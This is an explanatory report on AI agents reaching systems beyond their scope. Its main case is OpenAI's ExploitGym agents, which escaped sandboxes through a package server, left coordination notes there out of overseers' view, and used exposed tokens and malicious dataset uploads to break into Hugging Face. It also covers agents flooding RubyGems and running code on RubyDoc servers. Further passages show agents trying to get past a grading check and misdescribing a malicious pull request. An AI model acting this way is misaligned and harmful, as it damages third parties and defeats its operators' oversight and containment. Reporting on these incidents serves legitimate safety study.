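# AI agents that reach systems beyond their scope, and how open-source communities respond

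## What counts as unintended access by an AI agent?

An AI agent gains unintended access when it uses computer systems, accounts or data outside its task, against the wishes of whoever runs them. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, running in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. People use agents to write software, arrange travel and test networks for weaknesses, and in 2026 several agents reached systems that nobody had sent them to. In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets.

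Older computer-crime terms fit such cases badly because they imply an intruder who chose a target. An agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) has often asked for an ordinary task, or for hacking inside a closed exercise, and the agent gains unintended access while carrying out the request.

### How an agent works, and what limits it

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, supplies tools, instructions, limits and memory. At each step the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next call. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. The operator gives the model an objective but does not choose the steps. *ScopeBench* (2026),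 a test of whether agents keep to agreed limits in security work, defines an agent in much the same way, as a system that receives an objective and a set of tools, then plans and acts by itself until it meets the goal.

Four things normally confine an agent's actions. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Outbound network rules decide which outside addresses a program may contact. Access tokens, strings that let whoever holds them act as a given account, determine what the agent can open at those addresses. Written instructions specify what the model should leave alone.

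The research environment described in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident limited agents' access in several ways. Each run had its own isolated container, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Agents used a shared credential to fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, so they did not need to contact public registries. Some runs could also read web pages through a central filter. The rules were stricter for some workloads than for others, because only some tasks needed the web.

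Sandboxes, network rules and tokens work whatever the model writes, as long as they contain no flaw, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions contribute by giving coding agents harmless chores in two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the agent was allowed to do. In the paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped at a rate of 17.1% without that block and never with it. The harness mattered too. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model inside it, against 5.4% to 27.7% for three products with looser permission settings. Qu and colleagues are wary of Claude Code's zero rate because they think an agent shown its limits is matching its actions to the text, which is little evidence of how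 well it would work out the limits itself.

### Three questions

Whether a step counts as unintended access depends on three separate questions:

- What did the operator ask for?
- What did the owner of the resource permit?
- What did the technical controls allow?

An agent's scope is whatever its operator and the system's owner have both allowed. Access is unintended when it falls outside that scope and the operator did not want it. Access controls do not set the scope, so an agent can be out of scope even on a server that accepts its password. Investigators can still examine the controls to learn how the agent got in and, usually, where a fix is needed.

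Operators leave most limits unstated, so answering the first question often takes interpretation. Qu and colleagues use a formal rule. They call an action "overeager" if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a place the researchers had listed beforehand as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys. Intentions that the agent never carries out do not count, and neither does reading an ordinary file. The rule works well inside one person's directory, but it does not account for owners other than the user, and an agent with internet access soon encounters systems that belong to other people.

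An agent can overreach even within the user's own accounts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as calling an airport when the task did not require it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The user might find either one helpful. Only data overreach counts as access in this report.

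The three questions can have different answers in the same case. In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another on the package server. They did this without exploiting a flaw, because the credential OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files. The controls allowed the notes, but the operator had not asked for anything like them.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can look for a product on Amazon.com when its operator, the user, tells it to. Amazon, which owns the site, objected and sent a cease-and-desist letter. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court barred the assistant from Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the principle behind the order, which is that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users consent to it. On 4 August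 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the panel did so because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. That ruling came at a preliminary stage of the case. It concerns who accessed the computers and does not make a user's consent count as Amazon's. Whichever court is right, the access was intended, because the user wanted it.

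Operators can also be wrong about their own controls. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several hacking evaluations that reached real systems and finds that the task description, the evaluators' assumptions and the network configuration were inconsistent about which systems were real and reachable. In Anthropic's case, the instructions described an environment with no internet access, but the models had it. The models at first mistook real targets for simulated ones. An agent in that position can follow its instructions fairly closely and still access a third party's server.

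Some cases are borderline. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three occasions in October 2026 when agents in another organisation's evaluation probed the research institute's site and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data. The agents used a public website in ways its owner had not allowed, which is access only in a weak sense. Such attempts still belong in the record, since they may have differed from attempts that succeeded only because of luck or good security.

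### An invented example

In an invented case, a hydrology group runs an agent with open outbound access and gives it a one-line instruction to fetch the river-level dataset and compute monthly averages. The dataset is on a hosting site that requires a login. The agent searches the web, finds a configuration file that a stranger published with an access token still in it, and uses the token to download the data.

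The group asked for the dataset and said nothing about accounts. On any ordinary reading, the request covers access the group already has or can properly obtain, not the use of someone else's identity. Nobody else gave permission either. The stranger published the token by mistake, and the hosting site had given access to the stranger, not the group. The controls allowed the access, since the network rules let the agent's request out and the site accepted the token, but it was still unintended. If the group had wanted the data by any means, the access would have been intended but would still have lacked the owner's permission.

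Something close to this happened on 13 May 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run could not find a protein database file that its task required. The run was supposed to have web access. The agent guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and looked for it there using a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token.

Now suppose the token belongs to the hydrology group. If the group supplied it for this job, all three answers are yes and there is nothing to report. If the agent found it in a folder where the group kept it for another purpose, the site has still admitted an account holder, and whether the access was unintended depends on what the group would have wanted. This is data overreach, or possibly just initiative, and people will disagree about particular cases.

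Suppose instead that the dataset is on a public page with no login. The agent needs no token, and the download is within scope. American law leans toward the same conclusion. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

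An explicit ban doesn't always change the verdict. If the group had written "use only the credentials I have given you", the verdict on the stranger's token would be the same, though the ban would remove any doubt about what the group wanted. In the open-page version, a ban does reverse the verdict, because an agent told to work only from local files goes out of scope when it downloads the page, even though the page's owner has no complaint.

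A ban does not reliably stop an agent either. *ScopeBench* put agents in security exercises where they could reach the goal only by crossing a limit the user had stated, and estimated that they crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. This is compatible with Qu and colleagues' finding that Claude Code never overstepped, because every chore in their test could be finished within the limits. Agents seem much more likely to obey stated limits when they can do so without failing the task.

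### Attacks that people direct, and agents that attackers hijack

In autumn 2026 security companies reported a series of break-ins by agents that were doing what their operators wanted. Many of the agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework that a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published on 26 July. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes it as a tool for security teams to test systems that they own or have permission to assess. ARTEX contains no model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that it is a harness that gives an outside model a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks.

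Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group had used it against more than 200 organisations in eleven days, with confirmed activity after the break-in at nine of them. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, a human operator steered the agents at key decision points. By the time ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October, other users had copied the project more than 12,000 times on GitHub.

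Cairn, another open-source framework, needed less steering. Amazon's investigators found that an operator had given it a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machines. The agents worked for nearly a day and got in through a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application (Help Net Security, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*). Amazon's CJ Moses said they did so "without the operator choosing each next step" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

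So the amount of human direction along the way is a poor guide to whether access was intended. The Cairn agents chose almost all their own steps, but their access was intended because a person had named the victims and the goal. The access at Hugging Face was unintended because the agents were looking for answers to their test and no one had named the company as a target. The same framework can be involved in both intended and unintended access. When a researcher's ARTEX agent got out of a benchmark test and into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS, WorkOS called the contact unintended.

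A hijacked agent is harder to separate. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads the text carries them out. The operator did not want the result and the owner did not permit it, so the answers to the three questions are the same as for the stranger's token. The difference is that an adversary chose the aim, and the defence has to deal with hostile text. Qu and colleagues therefore exclude prompt injection from their definition and count only what agents do on harmless requests. The distinction is a little less clear in the Hugging Face case, where no attacker was involved but, according to OpenAI, messages from some agents led others to deviate from their goals.

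### Four settings

Most of the large cases arose while developers were training or testing models, and few in customer products. Safeguards differ between these settings, mostly for sensible reasons.

In training, a developer rewards a model for results on many tasks and adjusts it accordingly. Training is still shaping the model's conduct, so the developer cannot yet rely on it to behave well and relies mainly on sandboxes and network rules. OpenAI did not enable internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments it ran in May and June 2026. Some tasks then turned out to be accidentally impossible, including a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files behind links the agent could not open.

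An evaluation measures what a finished or nearly finished model can do. Developers often switch off their classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, because a filtered model would look less capable than it is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had disabled the safeguards of its general-release models for a July 2026 test in which its model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real GitHub project. A hacking evaluation therefore gives a capable model a task that calls for intrusion, with fewer filters than usual, so its safety depends on how well the test environment contains the model.

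In internal use, the developer's own staff use a model to work on the company's code and machines, sometimes before its public release. The agent needs working credentials for these real systems and couldn't do the work in a sealed sandbox, so protection has to come from narrow permissions, logs and some form of review.

Developers can add safeguards to a customer's product that would distort the results of an evaluation. OpenAI lists classifiers, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reran its hacking evaluation with the harness and instructions used in its products and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary,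 covered one kind of task, and were run by the company whose safeguards were in question.

A customer's agent also works among live files from the start, often without a sandbox, so a small misreading of an ordinary request can do serious damage. Qu and colleagues asked four coding products to tidy a folder that held two pieces of rubbish, two project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four deleted the credentials.

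## How did OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face, and what did they reach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a routine test of several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Within a week, agents working on the exercises had got onto the internet, logged in with tokens that strangers had left in public view, and taken control of machines that run parts of Hugging Face's platform.

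The published accounts draw on different records. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own server logs. Hugging Face had its platform logs and records it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI models, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices studying transcripts and messages. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, and their work did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

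### The exercises and their sandbox

In each ExploitGym task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", data that the program's defences normally block access to. The instructions allowed only one named flaw per task and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the named flaw, which makes those tasks impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI reviewed its own attempts and found that no model had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) correctly. If the estimate is right, that share should be at least 30%. The lower figure could mean that models sometimes reached the right answer by a forbidden route.

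The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents got packages through an internal OpenAI server running JFrog's Artifactory software, which stores copies of public packages and, when asked for one it doesn't have, fetches it from outside and stores it. OpenAI's rules limited where a container could send traffic, but the server made its own outside requests. An agent that could choose the address the server fetched from could, in effect, use the server to reach the internet.

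The agents also shared the server. Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could see what the others had fetched.

### Notes in the package store

The earliest trace OpenAI has found is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May an agent in training, stuck on the impossible spreadsheet exercise, tried to reach the missing files through the server. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which needed a protein database file, reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store to exchange messages.

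By 26 May, agents had used information on the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. On the same day, other agents reached the internet through WebCache, OpenAI's filter for web pages, and found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site, put a small relay program in a Space (an app hosted on the platform), and apply for access to two restricted benchmark datasets.

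OpenAI reports no evidence connecting this episode with the July intrusion, and says it came from an unrelated research workload. The two may well be unconnected, but any count of the times OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face accounts that did not belong to them should start in May.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package server, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on it. An alert on 27 June led staff to the board, but they let the run continue. Heavy agent traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and had a fresh copy running on 6 July, without the shared credential that new workloads would otherwise have received. The old messages were gone. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

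### The July message board

The rebuilt environment contained the agents for less than two days. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again, at a bug-tracking page for an open-source project. By then OpenAI was launching at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, according to Wijk and colleagues, and some had budgets that let them work for days.

This time the agents wrote their messages in the names of folders they created on the server. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the flaw it had to use could never yield the flag, and it asked whoever was there for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

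OpenAI dates the first write on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and describe a smaller board, built by another method, that was already active by 17:00. OpenAI may be dating the first test folder rather than the first message. PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before it used one to address anyone, which would put its first test folder close to 16:01.

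Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers immediately. They held back because they mistakenly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Much of the board's effort then went into getting past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

A long-running agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 took over its notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which delegated parts of the work. Agents split files into thousands of fragments to share them, set up personal mailboxes, and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared resources. Some began signing messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one agent had mistakenly posted under another's name. These conventions did not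 always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead.

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They count about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The raw record has 1.2 million entries because most entries are fragments of files. The researchers matched messages to transcripts and estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

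The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in that analysis, expect that others remain, and could not rule out deliberate misreporting by the model. Their account of the overall scale is probably sound because it rests on a stored record of the board, but their accounts of what particular agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

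### Onto the internet and into strangers' accounts

The times below are from OpenAI's report, in UTC, and mark the first crossing of each boundary in July.

| Boundary | First crossing |
|---|---|
| From OpenAI's research environment to the public internet | 8 July, 00:06 |
| The virtual machine around an agent's sandbox | 9 July |
| An application belonging to a customer of Modal | 9 July, 08:30 |
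| A stranger's account at a storage service | 9 July, 18:59 |
| Exposed tokens of Hugging Face users | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Secrets held by a Hugging Face dataset worker | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Commands on a dataset worker | 11 July, 16:07 |
| Hugging Face's clusters | around midnight, 11–12 July |
| Hugging Face's private code | 13 July, 00:50 |

The agents crossed these boundaries at different times. On 9 July, a day after others had reached the internet, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server instead.

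That route was awkward to use, and the agents soon found a better base. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application online that required no login. It was for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Agents took full control of the container it ran in, then used it to run scripts, send requests and pass on results. According to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the weakness lay in the customer's code and that Modal's own platform and isolation held. OpenAI agrees with that account.

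Accounts differ on when this step happened. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which works from Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first recovered command with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first code run there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's earlier time seems to be better evidence of when the agents got in, because it comes from logs left on the machine.

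OpenAI calls the storage service in the table "Organization 1". Agents found the credentials of one of its users in a public archive of pasted text, and used the account until 13 July to store attack files, stolen credentials and the results of their requests. They also relayed requests through two public services, one that takes screenshots of websites and one for testing web requests. OpenAI has found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that one account.

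The list may be incomplete. In late July OpenAI said its agent had broken into four accounts at four services. It didn't name the services, but a source told Reuters that Modal was one. OpenAI's August report gives details of only two, the Modal customer's application and the account at Organization 1.

On 10 July an agent known on the board as 38148c found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the platform and shared them. OpenAI counts 14 tokens and reports that the agent confirmed their accounts had permission to write to the platform. Wijk and colleagues count two working credentials. Other agents applied that day for access to restricted datasets through the normal process, and a few got it.

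The accounts also differ on what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar account. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, conclude that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scoring system worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no solution to steal.

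### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face opens and processes uploaded datasets on machines called workers, which run inside its production systems and must handle files from anyone with an account. Early on Saturday 11 July, 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset, and the worker that opened it returned some of its private settings, including credentials for the production environment.

At that point no agent had run a command on Hugging Face's machines. After another agent repeated the technique and posted it, hundreds stopped their other work and turned to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents active on the board in this period and found that more than 90% joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly.

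About eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure, an agent ran its own commands on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They installed a small program on workers. The program collected new instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and left its results there.

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across groups of machines called clusters. That evening, an agent with access to a worker gained full control of the machine that the worker ran on. Agents then used a stolen credential to list about 54 destinations in Hugging Face's Kubernetes systems and read one cluster's inventory with administrator-level access. Early on 12 July, they started their own programs in two connected clusters, which showed that they could change things as well as read them. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to having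 administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis had ranked as the attack's leading coordinators were no longer active. Wijk and colleagues do not know why but suspect that an outside process killed the runs. The attack slowed but continued, and almost a day later, agents that had kept running or had started since reached Hugging Face's private code.

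The agents reached the code with credentials taken from the clusters. One was a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which staff machines use to reach internal systems. Agents enrolled the Modal customer's container in that network and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July one agent changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change. Opening it set off the repository's automatic tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent described the malicious change in innocuous and inaccurate terms. The pull request was closed without being merged, and nothing from it went into production. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

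### How large the intrusion was

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. It reconstructed them from the agents' logs on the outside machine and matched them against its own records.

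The count includes actions outside Hugging Face. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the actions, more than a quarter, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered production. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677. For much the same reason, Hugging Face later corrected its description of the duration to say that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, with about two and a half inside its own infrastructure. The count probably also misses some actions, because some agents worked through OpenAI's package server and would have left few traces on the outside machine.

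The summary also refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues count about 700. Hugging Face could easily have mistaken many agents for one, because much of the traffic came from one outside base. Its first disclosure, on 16 July, was closer to the truth in describing a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

According to Hugging Face, a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). The agents worked faster and could try more paths at once than a human could.

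### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed customer content in five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. OpenAI describes two of the things the agents took, a 16-megabyte private archive of CyberGym material and a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. According to the summary reprinted by Schneier on Security, the only customer records the agents read were operational data tied to search queries on the dataset server.

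*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that five datasets is a poor measure of how far the intrusion went. The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, cloud accounts, VPN, code repositories and internal messaging platform, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. An intruder with other aims could have done a great deal with them.

The agents do not seem to have altered Hugging Face's public models, datasets, Spaces or published packages. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and Spaces, and said it had verified its published packages and container images as clean. It was still working out whether customer data was affected. The later summary repeats the finding for everything except the five datasets. The finding matters because developers download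 and run what Hugging Face hosts, so altered files could have carried the intrusion onto their machines. It rests on Hugging Face's own checks, as METR's and Redwood's investigators did not assess the extent of the compromise.

The agents used public parts of the site for more than the malicious uploads. They encrypted the 16-megabyte archive and stored it in pieces in a public dataset. They also copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one, where in principle anyone could have read them.

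### What each model did

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used. That model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, but its cyber classifiers were off for these agents.

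OpenAI attributes the main steps of the break-in to the research model: setting up the outside bases, taking the first secrets from a worker, setting up the command channels, and gaining access to code, cloud accounts, VPN and messaging. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part but did get into production. One repeated an attack that others had developed and ran code on a different worker, but Hugging Face's permissions kept it from seeing much beyond that machine. Another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset, and a third copied data from a private dataset to a public one. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also tested exposed tokens, created a repository on Hugging Face and used the stranger's account at Organization 1.

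The commercial model, as well as the experimental one, took part when it ran without its usual safeguards and could build on other agents' discoveries. It is hard to tell from these records how far it would have got alone.

### Disclosure and shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI dates that contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July.

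Meanwhile, agents were still at work inside OpenAI. On 19 July, some of them broke out of a container that held Artifactory and took full control of the underlying machine. In a separate run that day, agents on another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. OpenAI's timeline also lists agents using stolen cloud credentials that day to read 956 secrets from the service where the company stores them. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion because they did not contribute to it, although leftovers from the earlier attack gave some of the later agents their way in.

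An alert about this activity led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July. The next day it compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably the intruders. It said so publicly on 21 July. Staff disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and at first blocked all outbound access from the research sandboxes.

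By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, OpenAI found another saved version from the same family that the staff report had missed. It was still running with little traffic, and OpenAI shut it down too.

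## Which open-source registries and projects have agents reached?

Two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents in training at OpenAI flooded RubyGems, the main public registry for the programming language Ruby. Developers publish libraries there, called gems, which other developers install, often through unattended scripts. Then, in late July, agents in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub, a site where open-source developers share and discuss code.

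RubyGems publishes a new package immediately, before a person reviews it, and removes it later if there is a problem. A GitHub project accepts outside code only after one of its maintainers approves it.

### The flood of packages at RubyGems

On 12 May 2026, RubyGems was not accepting new accounts. Maciej Mensfeld of Mend.io, which helps secure the registry, wrote that day of a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages, "mostly targeting us, but some carrying exploits" (The Hacker News, 2026). It wasn't clear whom he meant by "us". Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* names Mend.io as the main target. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* names RubyGems itself, which fits the later findings better.

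RubyGems' maintainers first told users they were facing a "DDoS attack", a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. By the next day they were describing it as spam from bot accounts, which had pushed more than 500 junk packages, some carrying exploits. New accounts had been appearing every two to three minutes, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mesazhi's *OpenAI konfirmon se agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale shkaktuan ndërprerje të një shërbimi*. RubyGems blocked the accounts, removed the packages and reopened registration on 16 May. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500'den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* notes that existing users could publish and download throughout.

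Socket, a security company, studied a cluster of more than 150 packages and named the campaign GemStuffer. The contents made little sense as an attack because they were copied from public web pages. They included calendars, agenda lists and committee links from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket's closest guess was an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. It also considered other explanations, including ordinary spam and a trial run for a self-spreading program. Joseph Edwards, a Socket researcher, later said his colleagues had suspected AI early on because of the speed of the uploads and the package names.

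The link to OpenAI became public on 11 September, when *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to the company's internal agents, partly because hundreds of the package names contained "oai". OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. According to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026), this happened during a training run. The agents had tasks such as filling in tables and preparing reports, and OpenAI says they used RubyGems because the training environment did not give them full internet access.

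The agents probably used the registry to get public council documents because they could reach it but had no direct way to reach the councils' websites. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* treats it as unexplained that the agents did not simply download the council pages. Kitts and colleagues say they do not know why the agents chose this method, since they had only the published packages to work from and could not read the agents' reasoning.

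The agents reached the council pages indirectly, through RubyDoc.info, a separate service that automatically builds documentation for RubyGems packages. According to the researchers, the agents published packages with settings that made RubyDoc's servers run the agents' own code. Those servers could reach the open web, so the code used them to fetch the pages. The results then went into new packages on RubyGems, where an agent with access to the registry could read them.

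Kitts and colleagues date the earliest package to 5 May and count more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems reports removing more than 500. Part of the difference may come from how they counted, because Socket saw the agents publish repeated versions of the same package. After registration closed, agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June, a month after sign-ups had reopened.

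### What OpenAI and RubyGems have confirmed

In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents used RubyGems to get onto the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The company promised to investigate further. The statement doesn't mention RubyDoc or any attempt to take other people's credentials, and it doesn't give the number of packages involved.

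"Benign" fairly describes the council agendas, but not the method used to collect them. One agent left a comment describing its code as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs", which Willison (2026) quotes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* as evidence of what the packages were for. Others had files called evil.rb and exploit.rb. Programmers also give names like these to harmless security tests, so the labels are weak evidence of a wish to do damage. They are better evidence that the model could describe its actions as an attack while carrying them out.

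The claim that the campaign ran code on RubyDoc's servers rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the packages, though they also spoke to the people who run the service. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) repeats the claim in its headline, where RCE means remote code execution, or running programs on someone else's machine. The council pages inside the packages support the claim, since something with web access must have fetched them, but they don't prove that RubyDoc's servers fetched them every time.

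A more serious allegation concerns API keys, which let RubyGems users publish from their own tools. Someone with another user's key could release a malicious version of a trusted library under that user's name, and it would reach people who have used the library for years. Kitts and colleagues found that on 12 May agents tried to obtain such keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server that nobody had yet reported. Others discovered the flaw independently in July, and RubyGems patched it.

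The attempt to steal keys is visible in the packages, and RubyGems confirmed to the researchers that the method could have worked. It required a user with the right version of the software to log in within an hour of the attack, through one particular server in the network that delivers the site. RubyGems reviewed its records extensively and found no sign that anyone had obtained keys this way, but the researchers still do not rule it out.

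RubyGems has been slower than OpenAI to accept that AI agents were responsible. According to Dünya, the registry says it cannot prove from its own data who or what wrote the packages. This caution is reasonable, because its logs show accounts and uploads but not the software behind them. Colby Swandale of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, published an update on the same day as the researchers' report. Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* lists that update under a title that still calls the events a "spam-publishing campaign". TechRadar mistakenly credits the researchers' report to RubyGems, which makes it look as though the registry had reached the report's conclusions itself.

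The harm RubyGems has established is modest. New users could not register for four days, and a small team spent its time clearing out junk. If the researchers are right, someone else also used RubyDoc's servers for their own purposes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them its agents were responsible.

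In July, agents also used a Ruby package on OpenAI's own Artifactory server to attack the company's systems. That attack was separate from the flood at the public registry.

### The UK institute's test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests advanced models for risks, including how useful they would be to an attacker. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

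AISI's *Incident Report* describes a set-up in which agents ran in isolated virtual machines but had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also arranged for the models' cyber classifiers to be turned off. No agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The network controls allowed the agents onto the web, but AISI had not asked them to do anything to the people they found there, and those people had not agreed to it.

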